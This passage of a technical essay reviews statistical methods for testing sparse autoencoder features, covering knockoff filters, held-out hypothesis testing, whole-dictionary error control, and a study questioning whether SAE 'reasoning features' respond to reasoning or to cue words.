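The smallest threshold that qualifies is 0.3, so the rule selects ten features. It does not stop at 0.9, even though the ratio exceeds 0.2 at several thresholds between 0.9 and 0.3.

Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features had *W* at or above it. Exactly 11 features must have had *W* at or below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 0.101. At a target of 0.1, the rule returns either no features or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1.

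### Information given the other features

Knockoffs test a conditional null hypothesis. Candès and colleagues call a feature null if the label is independent of it once all the other features are known. Comparing frequencies tests a marginal hypothesis, which ignores the other features.

Suppose a feature fires on 30% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's, and a duplicate fires on exactly the same responses. Both have a frequency difference of 20 percentage points, and both would pass a marginal test. But once we know whether one fired, the other adds no information about which model wrote the response, so both are null in the conditional sense. If either is removed, the other stops being null. If the second feature also fires on a few other responses at random, the first adds information and the second doesn't, although their frequency differences are almost the same.

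A feature can also have no difference in frequency between the models and still not be null under the hypothesis that knockoffs test. Suppose model A writes code in 40% of its responses and comments the code in half of those, while model B writes code in 20% and always comments it. A feature for code comments fires on 20% of each model's responses, so its frequency difference is zero. But among responses with code, those without comments all come from model A, while those with comments are equally likely to come from either model, so the comment feature is not null.

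Candès and colleagues argue that marginal tests usually test the wrong hypothesis. Their example is genetics, where a harmless marker can be associated with a disease only because it lies near a gene that matters. This argument is weaker when the goal is to describe how two models' texts differ. If model A's responses activate a feature for tables more often than model B's, the texts differ in that way even if a feature for pipe characters carries the same information. The conditional hypothesis is more useful for shortening a list, for example when eight of the top twenty features all respond to code.

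In Enkhbayar's experiment, "all the other features" means the other 511 he kept. A selected feature may add information only because the feature that would have made it redundant was among the 32,256 he dropped.

### What the 129 selected features show

The paper's claim that 75% of the features carry no signal doesn't follow from the method. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is small, because its knockoff resembles it too closely, or because a near-duplicate took its place in the regression. The paper's results contain weak evidence of such features. In total, 332 of the 512 features had a positive *W*. Excluding the 129 selected features and the 11 with large negative values leaves 372, of which 203 had a positive *W* and 169 did not. If all 372 were null and the knockoffs were valid, the split should be about even, and a surplus of positive values this large would occur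 only about 4% of the time.

The FDR limits only the average share of false discoveries over repetitions, so it does not support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. Here the number of null features among the 129 varies roughly like the number of heads thrown before the twelfth tail, which averages 12 but falls between 4 and 23 in about 95% of attempts. Even with perfect knockoffs, the false share could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

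The paper reports a Cohen's *d* of 1.79 as evidence that the selected features are distinct, meaning that their average *W* is 1.79 standard deviations above that of the rejected features. But the selection itself creates such a gap. Drawing 512 numbers from a single normal distribution and splitting off the highest 129 would give a *d* of about 2.7.

The 77.4% accuracy is no better as support, because it was measured on the sentences used to fit the regression. The paper also describes it inconsistently, once as the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the selected features and once as the accuracy of the regression on all 1,024 columns. The difference matters because an unpenalised linear fit to 4,096 random labels would get about 57% of them right with 129 columns of noise and about 72% with 1,024. The penalty would lower these figures somewhat. Some of the features surely track sentiment,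 but accuracy on new sentences would show how much.

A null feature's *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the knockoff filter uses the negative values to estimate the false discovery rate. Chance is therefore enough to explain the strongly negative values, the lowest of which is −0.445, though Enkhbayar interprets these features as misleading patterns that the filter correctly caught. A knockoff also cannot contain information about the label that the real features lack.

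Two design choices further limit the result. Ranking features by average activation did not use the labels, so it adds no false discoveries, but it favors features that fire often. Feature 26371 fired on only 5.2% of sentences but was still included because its activation averaged about 3 when it fired, and it had the third-highest *W*. An equally strong feature active on 1% of sentences would have averaged 0.03, well below every feature in the paper's top ten. The paper also used a single set of knockoffs from one random seed. A different seed would give different coefficients and probably a different list, with features near the threshold changing most.

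Repeating the knockoff draw would show how many of the 129 features are selected again. *Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control* (2019) runs the procedure on several sets of knockoffs and combines the results, and *SelectPFN* (2026) mentions a later "derandomization" method with the same purpose. Either method would take little compute with only 512 features.

### Normal copies of mostly-zero activations

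The guarantee depends on the knockoffs matching the features' distribution. The paper's abstract correctly states that the finite-sample guarantee rests on a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the activations, but its introduction contradicts this by claiming control "regardless of the underlying distribution" and without assuming normality.

SAE activations are far from normally distributed. Feature 26371 is never negative and is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences. Its Gaussian knockoff is often negative and practically never exactly zero, so counting the zeros reveals which column is real. Swapping the two columns therefore changes the joint distribution, so the first condition fails.

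*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), by Barber, Candès and Samworth, bounds how much the FDR can increase when the assumed feature distribution is wrong. The bound depends on a measure of distance between the assumed and true distributions of each feature given the others. SAE activations are often exactly zero, but a normal distribution gives that value a probability of zero. Assuming a normal distribution therefore makes the distance infinite, and the bound places no limit on the increase in the FDR.

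Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove a more favorable result in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*. Gaussian knockoffs keep the FDR at its target in large samples, even for some data that take only two values, provided the statistic *W* depends only on means and covariances. In the paper's test on genetic mutations in HIV, which are categorical, the FDR was near the target of 0.2 in almost all cases.

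Enkhbayar's case falls outside the proof, though perhaps not far outside. The theorems cover statistics based on simple correlations, least-squares coefficients and a corrected form of the lasso, but not penalised logistic coefficients. They also assume many strong effects and a limit on how often features take extreme values. With the correlation statistic and heavy-tailed features, the number of features must be small relative to the square root of the sample size, but here there are 512 features and that square root is 64.

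Roquero Gimenez and colleagues tested logistic coefficients on 30 features simulated from a mixture of three normal distributions. Ten features affected the label, ten were merely correlated with those, and ten were unrelated. At a target FDR of 0.2, knockoffs from the correct mixture gave an FDR of 0.18, but knockoffs from a single normal distribution gave 0.56. The single distribution missed most of the correlations, so the ten correlated features appeared useful in the regression while their knockoffs did not, and the procedure selected the original features.

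Chatbot responses probably resemble that mixture more than a single normal distribution. Features that fire together in code may be unrelated in a poem or a letter, but a single covariance matrix averages over all three. Film reviews are more alike, so the problem may have been less severe for Enkhbayar.

In *When Knockoffs fail*, Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2024) note that the exchange condition is hard to test and propose a diagnostic for it. In the 2025 version, they describe a massive increase in false positives when the condition fails. They restored error control in simulations and in partly simulated brain-imaging data by building each knockoff from a model that predicts the original feature from all the others.

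*Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds knockoffs for data with many zeros. It uses a distribution with extra probability at zero and links the features through a Gaussian model of their correlations. The method was designed for counts, such as those of gut bacteria, but the number of tokens on which a feature fires is also a count.

Nobody appears to have tried either repair on SAE features or checked Enkhbayar's error rate. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies knockoffs to a network's input variables instead. Guo and colleagues cite Enkhbayar, but only to note that controlling selection errors does not test what a feature does when someone changes it. A researcher could check the error rate directly and fairly simply by taking the real activations, generating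 artificial labels from 50 chosen features, running the whole procedure, and counting how many selected features were not among the 50.

### Benjamini-Hochberg on the same features

Enkhbayar did not compare his method with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and a comparison of the two lists would be hard to interpret because ordinary p-values test the marginal hypothesis. If the 4,096 sentences were evenly split between positive and negative, and a feature fired on half of them, the difference in its firing rate between the two groups would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If 256 of the 512 features passed at an FDR of 0.1, the p-value threshold would be 0.05, and a difference of about 3 points would be enough to pass. Even if the Benjamini-Hochberg list were much longer than the knockoff list of 129, that would not mean it contained more errors, because a redundant feature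 with a real difference counts as a true discovery under Benjamini-Hochberg and a false one under knockoffs.

The two methods also handle correlated features differently. Correlations weaken the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, although Candès and colleagues say the FDR usually stays below its target. They worry more about how widely the share of false discoveries varies from one sample to the next.

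Knockoffs work however the features are correlated, because the copies reproduce the correlations and the signs of the null statistics remain independent. But they require the features' whole joint distribution, while the p-value for a frequency difference requires only independent responses or independent pairs. Independence is the safer assumption for mostly-zero activations, so Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice when the question is whether frequencies differ.

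The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is not an easy substitute for knockoffs when the question is whether a feature matters given the other features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. The standard p-value of a feature with no effect fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations, and below 0.001 in about 2%. Benjamini-Hochberg depends on small p-values being rare for null features, so it would make too many false discoveries with these.

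Their conditional randomization test gives valid p-values. It repeatedly replaces one feature with random values drawn from its distribution given the others, and recalculates that feature's importance each time. Like knockoffs, it requires the features' distribution, but it takes many regressions per feature, while knockoffs take one in total. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that the test has the advantage of needing only each feature's distribution given the rest, while knockoffs must satisfy the exchange condition for all features at once.

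### Knockoffs for comparing two models

To compare two models, a researcher would replace the sentiment label with the name of the model that wrote each response. Knockoffs remain valid even though the split between the models is fixed at half and half. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows this for studies in which researchers choose the numbers of patients and healthy people in advance.

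Model-X knockoffs assume independent responses, but when both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, the 2,000 responses are not independent. *Where to Intervene* (2025) adapts knockoffs to dependent data, but for an agent learning from a sequence of actions. A simple remedy is to keep one of the two responses to each prompt at random, which leaves about 500 independent responses per model. For a feature that fires on 10% of responses, the standard error of the frequency difference would then be 1.9 percentage points, twice the 0.95 points of a paired comparison in which the two models' firings have a correlation of 0.5.

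The size of the dictionary is another obstacle, since 1,000 responses are too few to estimate the correlations among 65,536 features reliably. More text would help. The case-control paper shows that knockoffs built from healthy people alone are valid, because a null feature has the same distribution given the other features in both groups. By the same reasoning, knockoffs built from one model's responses alone are valid when comparing two models. A researcher could therefore generate a very large number of extra responses from the cheaper model and estimate the distribution from those, though a normal distribution would still fit them badly.

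Even with perfect knockoffs, the method can miss differences the researcher cares about, because it tests whether a feature helps identify the author once all the other features are known. Suppose one feature fires on every response from model A and none from model B, perhaps because A always opens with the same phrase. That feature alone identifies the author, so every other feature is null. This includes a feature for tables that fires on 60% of A's responses and 5% of B's. With only one non-null feature, knockoff+ at a target of 0.1 would usually select nothing.

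## Testing a few selected features or the whole dictionary: two designs from social science

Social scientists also compare groups of texts, such as speeches from two political parties or survey answers from people who did and did not read a news article. Two papers use SAEs for this and correct for the number of tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) selects 20 features on one part of the data, has a language model describe each one, and tests the descriptions on the rest. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) tests every feature in the dictionary at once and describes only those that pass.

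### Twenty hypotheses on held-out text

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, starts from a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole document, so each feature has one activation per document instead of one per token. The researchers train new SAEs on each dataset, with 288 to 4,096 features in total, because the features need to cover only the subjects in that dataset.

To select features, Movva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts an outcome from all the activations. They use the same kind of penalty as Enkhbayar and adjust it until only 20 features have nonzero coefficients. For each of these features, GPT-4o reads ten texts on which the feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, then proposes a description. It does this three times, and Movva and colleagues keep the description that best separates strong from weak activations.

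For the test, GPT-4o-mini labels whether each of the 20 concepts is present in each held-out text. A second regression predicts the outcome from these labels alone. A hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. All four produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic groups documents into topics, NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons, and HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labeled examples. The last four columns give the number of significant hypotheses.

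| Dataset and outcome | Training texts | Held-out texts | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: which of two got more clicks | 8,800 pairs | 4,400 pairs | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews: star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches in Congress: speaker's party | 114,000 | 12,000 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | | | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

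NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to read every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts to keep costs down. That may explain part of the gap on Yelp and Congress, but not on Headlines, where all the methods used the full training set and the gap was widest.

The count is higher when the hypotheses are varied, because the second regression tests what each one adds to the other 19. A hypothesis can therefore be significant even if it describes almost no difference on its own. In the Congress data, speeches that discuss economic growth came from Republicans only 1 percentage point more often than other speeches did, yet this hypothesis was among the 15 significant ones. Anyone using the method to describe how two groups differ should also report the difference for each hypothesis alone.

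Movva and colleagues kept identical headlines, and all excerpts from one speech, on the same side of the split. But fewer than 600 members of Congress gave the 12,000 held-out speeches, and members repeat themselves. A regression that treats the speeches as independent will probably give p-values that are too small, as happens when many responses share a prompt.

The limit of 20 also left out real differences. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses for Congress, 33 were significant. Of these, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other.

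### Every feature at once

Carlson's datasets are much smaller, too small to train an SAE on, so he uses one that other researchers already trained on a Gemma model. As in Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, he records only whether each feature fires anywhere in a text.

His main examples are experiments in which some participants, chosen at random, receive a treatment before they write. The estimand, meaning the quantity the analysis is meant to estimate, is the treatment's average effect on the probability that a feature fires:

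$$\theta_j = E[Y_{ij}(1) - Y_{ij}(0)].$$

Here $Y_{ij}(1)$ is 1 if feature *j* would fire on person *i*'s text with the treatment, and $Y_{ij}(0)$ is 1 if it would fire without the treatment. In a simple experiment, the estimate is the difference between the two groups in how often the feature fires. Carlson also allows regression coefficients that adjust for participants' characteristics.

He controls the *k*-family-wise error rate, the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries. With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary family-wise error rate. With *k* = 5, the researcher accepts up to four false discoveries in exchange for a lower threshold. To find the threshold, Carlson uses a multiplier bootstrap, which replaces resampling with random weights. When each difference is divided by its standard error, the procedure has four steps:

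1. Calculate each text's contribution to each feature's estimate, and subtract the feature's average contribution.
2. Draw one random number per text from a standard normal distribution, and multiply all of that text's contributions by it.
3. Add up the weighted contributions for each feature, divide by the standard error of that sum, and record the *k*-th largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold, *c*.

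The procedure uses the same random number for all of a text's features, which preserves the correlations between them, as shuffling whole responses does. With *k* = 1, it records the maximum statistic. Carlson then uses a step-down procedure that can lower the threshold after the first discoveries.

The same threshold gives a confidence interval for every feature, $\hat\theta_j \pm c \times SE_j$. With *k* = 1, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain their true values. The winner's curse still inflates the largest estimates, but their intervals remain valid even though the researcher picked those features for their large estimates. With *k* = 5, up to four intervals may miss their true values, and those could be the ones at the top of the list.

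The guarantee requires independent texts, an SAE chosen without looking at those texts, and enough variation in every feature. Carlson drops features that are constant in the sample, but a feature that fires on three of 758 texts stays in, and a normal approximation is poor for so few cases.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples. For *n* texts and *p* features, (log *pn*)<sup>5</sup>/*n* must approach zero, and *k* must stay small. With 758 texts and 5,420 features, that ratio is about 1,080. The theorem alone is therefore weak support for samples of this size, though the error rate may still be right. Carlson recommends a placebo test, in which the researcher assigns the treatment labels at random, reruns the procedure and counts the discoveries, all of which must be false. In one of his experiments, the count stayed within the permitted number until *k* exceeded 1,700.

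### What Carlson found

Carlson reanalysed four published experiments. In the first, some participants read an explanation that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and wrote their own explanation the next day. In the second, participants read a news article about either inflation or tourist attractions. In the third, participants saw a tweet that did or did not suggest an article had persuaded someone who joined a campaign against defunding the police, then explained why that person had joined. In the fourth, managers and human resources staff wrote a company email with or without access to ChatGPT.

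| Experiment | Texts | Features tested | Found, *k* = 1 | Found, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News article on inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Campaign tweet | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

A Bonferroni correction would have found 97 features in the first experiment, so accounting for correlations added only nine. Allowing four false discoveries added another 56.

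The original researchers had coded the answers by hand for 16 possible causes of inflation and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. A feature described as "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'" rose by nearly as much. Carlson also found changes outside the 16 categories, including more words about greed.

The *k* = 5 guarantee is more useful for longer lists. Four false discoveries would be 2% of the 162 features in the first experiment but 24% of the 17 in the second. Unlike control of the false discovery rate, the guarantee still holds if the researcher reports only part of the list. If someone picks the ten most interesting of the 162 features, there is still at least a 95% probability that no more than four are false, but four would be 40% of the selection.

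Carlson also shows how to limit the share of false discoveries in a single list, not just the average share across many lists. For the first experiment, his rule would add the 13 features that came closest to passing. Even if all 13 were false, there would be at least a 95% probability that the resulting 175 features included at most 17 false discoveries, or just under 10%. For the list of 17 features, the rule would return nothing at a 10% limit, because four false discoveries would already exceed it.

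### How much evidence each design needs

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts, and a feature fires on about 10% of responses. The table shows how large the observed difference in the feature's frequency between the models must be to pass, if the features are independent and we treat the two models' responses as separate samples.

| Test | Responses per model | p-value threshold | Standard error | Difference needed |
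|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 features, on half the prompts | 500 | 0.0025 | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| One of 65,536, no false discoveries (*k* = 1) | 1,000 | 0.00000076 | 1.3 points | 6.6 points |
| One of 65,536, up to four false discoveries (*k* = 5) | 1,000 | about 0.00003 | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |

As in the earlier example with 40 features, the larger standard error cancels most of the gain from testing fewer features. The feature must also reach the top 20 on the other half of the prompts. If the researcher ranks features by frequency difference, reaching the top 20 takes a difference of nearly 7 points, more than either whole-dictionary test requires.

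Splitting therefore has little advantage at this sample size if the researcher only wants to know which features differ. It is less of a drawback with 200,000 restaurant reviews, because a feature with a large difference will almost certainly still be selected. Splitting Carlson's 138 emails would leave 69 for each step.

Carlson gives three other reasons not to select features by how well they predict the outcome. Selection limits what researchers can discover, gives them another choice they could adjust to get a preferred result, and can remove features that have a real effect but predict the outcome poorly. For example, a feature that fires on 3% of model A's responses and none of model B's would easily pass a test of the whole dictionary, but a regression limited to 20 features might drop it because it explains only about 1.5% of the variation in which model wrote a response.

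Testing descriptions is different because someone has to select them first. A language model would have to make 131 million yes-or-no judgments to test one description per feature on all 2,000 responses, but only 20,000 to test 20 descriptions on 1,000 held-out responses.

### When a description does not fit its feature

Movva and colleagues test the concept that the language model described, while Carlson tests the feature itself. The two tests can give different results if the description is poor.

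Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions of one Yelp feature and compared the best with the worst. The best was about disputes over billing or refunds, and on held-out reviews this concept explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. The worst was about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, which explained 0.3% and had no significant correlation with ratings. Carlson's test would have given the same result for the feature under either description, and a reader who saw only the worst one would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the result.

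Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two results can differ. Let *S* be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the concept, or between texts on which the feature does and does not fire. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S_{concept} - S_{feature}| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}], \Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}.$$

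Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature.

The limit is of little use when differences are small. Suppose a feature fires on 12% of model A's responses and 8% of model B's. Model A then wrote 60% of the responses on which it fires and 49% of the others, so *S* for the feature is 11 percentage points. If the concept appears in as many responses as the feature fires on, and both recall and precision are 80%, *S* for the concept can differ from *S* for the feature by up to 22 points, so the concept might be equally common in both models' responses. To rule that out, both recall and precision would have to be above 90%.

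Neither paper's score for descriptions fully measures this fit. Movva and colleagues score a description on texts where the feature fires strongly or weakly, so the score does not show whether the description fits texts where the feature is inactive. Carlson has a language model use the description to predict whether the feature fires on held-out texts, and calls a feature well interpreted if more than 75% of the predictions are correct. But if a feature fires on 5% of texts, a description that matches no text gives correct predictions 95% of the time. None of the three features that passed with *k* = 1 in the news experiment met even this standard. The description of one of them was about the word "a" or "an" before "result".

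A hypothesis can also be true when the feature behind it is a false discovery. Suppose a feature for numbered lists reaches the top 20 by chance, and the language model describes it too broadly as "uses structured formatting". If one of the models being compared uses more headings and tables, the description will pass on held-out responses even though the feature does not differ between them.

### Discovering concepts and measuring them

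In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They were responding to several disappointing results. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's original activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

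In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept at the start. An SAE has no obvious advantage there, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. When the researcher does not know which concept to look for, an SAE supplies thousands of candidates. Peng and colleagues list model comparison as one such use, and cite a study that found OLMo2-13B better than OLMo2-7B at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

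They add that once an SAE has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for it directly and stop using the activations. An unreliable feature then does limited harm, because labeling the texts will expose a false lead.

The same five researchers wrote this paper and the HypotheSAEs paper, which is one of their two main positive examples. Later comparisons by Kempf and colleagues are less favorable to SAEs, since a method without one found differences between models about as accurately. The advantage of SAEs in discovery may therefore depend on the task and on which language model the rival method uses.

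Carlson cites the same argument in support of his method, but his effect sizes depend on how accurately the SAE's features detect what they are taken to measure. Suppose model A uses tables in 14% of its responses and model B in 2%, and a feature fires on half of the responses with tables and on no others. The test would correctly detect a difference but estimate it at 6 percentage points instead of 12. Labelling the responses for tables directly would give the right figure, if the labels were accurate.

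### Applying both designs to two models

With HypotheSAEs, the outcome to predict would be which model wrote each response. The Headlines analysis is a useful template because it also compares paired texts. Movva and colleagues subtracted one headline's activations from the other's and used the differences to predict which headline got more clicks. To compare two models, a researcher would put the two responses to each prompt in random order, subtract their activations, and predict which response came from model A. The subtraction cancels anything the prompt contributes equally to both responses.

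As with knockoffs, the selection step needs care if one feature almost identifies the model by itself, because the other 19 features might then be those that correct the regression's few remaining mistakes rather than those with the largest frequency differences. Differences in response length can also influence the selection. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables the researcher chooses. If response length were one of them, a feature would have to help identify the model in a way that length alone doesn't.

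Jiang and colleagues' model comparisons already included most of these steps, but not held-out responses or a significance threshold. For their maximum of ten hypotheses, the corrected threshold would be 0.005. If the same differences appeared on 1,000 new prompts, Grok-4's 45.6-point lead over GPT-5 in asking for more context would easily meet this threshold. In an unpaired test, GPT-OSS-120B's smallest lead, 2.6 points over DeepSeek R1, would meet it only if the behaviour appeared in roughly 4% of responses or fewer.

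In Carlson's design, the choice of model is the treatment and the feature is the outcome. Each prompt contributes +1 if the feature fires only on model A's response, −1 if it fires only on model B's, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the frequency difference. If each model gives several responses per prompt, the researcher first averages over them, so the prompt remains the independent unit.

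The standard error in the earlier paired example was 0.95 points. An observed difference of 6 points would therefore have an interval of about 1.3 to 10.7 points with *k* = 1, or about 2 to 10 points with *k* = 5, if the 65,536 features were independent.

Carlson's ChatGPT experiment is close to such a comparison, and its discoveries overlap like the code features in the earlier example. Three of the 128 features responded to the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well", and others responded to single words in it, such as "finds". A researcher would have to group such features before writing hypotheses, whereas the regression in HypotheSAEs tends to keep only one or two from each group.

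## Features that pass correction and are still misread

Corrections for multiple testing reduce the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones, but people can still misinterpret a real difference. For example, they may attribute it to the concept in the feature's label when it was caused by response length or stock phrases.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this mistake in research on reasoning. Several groups had compared texts in which a model reasons step by step with other texts, picked the SAE features with the largest differences, and called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues selected features the same way, then tested whether those features responded to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "let".

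### Thresholds that chance almost never passes

The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of questions on general subjects. For each dataset, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 texts with 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens and kept each feature's largest activation. A feature then had to pass three thresholds:

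- **Cohen's *d* of at least 0.3.** This is the feature's mean activation on reasoning texts minus its mean on ordinary texts, divided by the pooled standard deviation of the activations.
- **A Bonferroni-corrected Mann-Whitney p-value of at most 0.01.** The Mann-Whitney test ranks all 2,000 activations together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than a random mixture would give. It does not assume that activations follow a normal distribution.
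- **A ROC-AUC of at least 0.6.** This is the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen ordinary text. A useless feature scores 0.5.

If a feature is scored only on whether it fires, and ties count as half, its ROC-AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in firing frequency between the two classes. A score of 0.6 then requires a difference of 20 percentage points.

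Chance would almost never produce such features. With 1,000 texts in each group and no real difference between the groups, the standard error is about 0.045 for *d* and at most 0.013 for the ROC-AUC. The cutoff for *d* is therefore nearly seven standard errors from its no-difference value, and the cutoff for the ROC-AUC is nearly eight. The Bonferroni threshold for an SAE with 16,384 features is about five standard errors. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest *d* among those that passed.

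The Mann-Whitney test's null hypothesis, that a feature's activation has the same distribution in both kinds of text, is almost certainly false for these features. But worked solutions also differ from web pages in subject, vocabulary, format and how often the writer says "I", and a feature that responds to any of these differences can pass all three thresholds. Testing more texts would make the p-values smaller but wouldn't make it clearer which difference the feature responds to.

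### Adding the words without the reasoning

To test whether each feature responded to particular words or to reasoning, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated it in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They used eight methods. The simplest put three of these tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. Others scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced existing words with them, or inserted sequences of two or three tokens. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and recalculated *d*.

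Each feature was classified by its largest *d* across the eight methods. Taking the largest of eight values is a form of selection, but it has little effect here. With 500 passages in each group, a *d* of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero, so fewer than one feature in 100 would reach it by chance under at least one of the eight methods.

The table adds up the results over both reasoning datasets and all the layers tested.

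| Model | Layers | Features tested | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17, 22, 27 | 600 | 224 | 67 | 111 | 198 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17, 22, 27 | 600 | 319 | 74 | 105 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 200 | 71 | 26 | 39 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 200 | 63 | 35 | 52 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 178 | 12 | 11 | 56 | 99 |
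| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 200 | 3 | 25 | 71 | 101 |

In the paper's three main models, between 45% and 90% of the features in each configuration responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Ranking by ROC-AUC or by the ratio of firing frequencies gave much the same result as ranking by *d*, so a different score does not remove the confound. Including these two scores and the additional models widens the range to between 43% and 96%.

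These percentages include small effects, which are weaker evidence. For example, a feature that responds strongly to a chain of deductions and slightly to a stray "therefore" would count as weakly token-driven. If only large effects are counted, the share is 44% for the three main models but 4% for the two Gemma 2 models.

For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, with the mathematics dataset, the best token insertion closed 94% of the gap in the candidate features' mean activation between ordinary and reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate that mean. The mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. The median across features rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

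### Why an SAE may prefer the words

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose reasoning texts share one stable cue, such as the word "wait", but vary widely in everything else about how they reason. The cue occupies one direction in the activation, and the rest is spread thinly over many. If the SAE's directions are at right angles to one another, the sparsity penalty λ turns each coordinate *x* of the activation into

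$$z = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

Every coordinate shrinks by λ/2, and those smaller than λ/2 become zero. Suppose the cue word has strength 1, the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue word's strength falls to 0.7. Each of the other coordinates is typically about 0.1, so 99.7% of them become zero. The SAE's features retain the cue word and almost nothing of the rest of the reasoning, even though its dictionary contained every direction needed to represent both.

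The argument doesn't cover how an SAE learns its directions, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments rather than to describe real SAEs. It still suggests that the problem will be worst for behaviours that vary in form but come with a fixed phrase. In a model comparison, these behaviours could include asking for clarification, refusing a request and offering more help.

### Searching for counterexamples

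Some features barely responded to the inserted tokens. For up to 20 of these per configuration, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to propose what pattern the feature detected and write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's highest value on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The search stopped once it had three of each kind, or after ten rounds.

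One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on a passage working out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of seven. It also fired on an account of stocking a break room with coffee beans, written with words such as "first", "next" and "thoroughly". It did not fire on a plain restatement of the sticker problem with the same subtraction. Gemini concluded that the feature detected a style of first-person writing.

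None of the 248 features tested in the three main models met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 tested in the other three. The strict definition requires a feature to fire reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on text that merely contains the same phrases, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning. A search for failures could reject a feature because of a few artificial examples, even if the feature separated the two kinds of text well on natural ones. Ma and colleagues report no trial with a feature known to meet the definition, so their result does not show how often their procedure would recognise one.

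Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. A passage planning the order in which to pack fragile china arguably contains reasoning. Another counterexample paraphrases a model's account of how it was choosing an answer as a plain statement of the answer, which changes more than the wording.

A comparison of the two datasets supports the main finding without relying on Gemini's judgment. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning were also in the top 100 for general questions. Features that respond to reasoning itself should appear in both lists. The low overlap fits the explanation that the features respond to each dataset's particular language, but the evidence is weakened because lists can also differ when many features have similar scores.

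Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that others would interpret as representing reasoning. Their experiments do not rule out that a feature responds to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that a model represents reasoning across many features at once.

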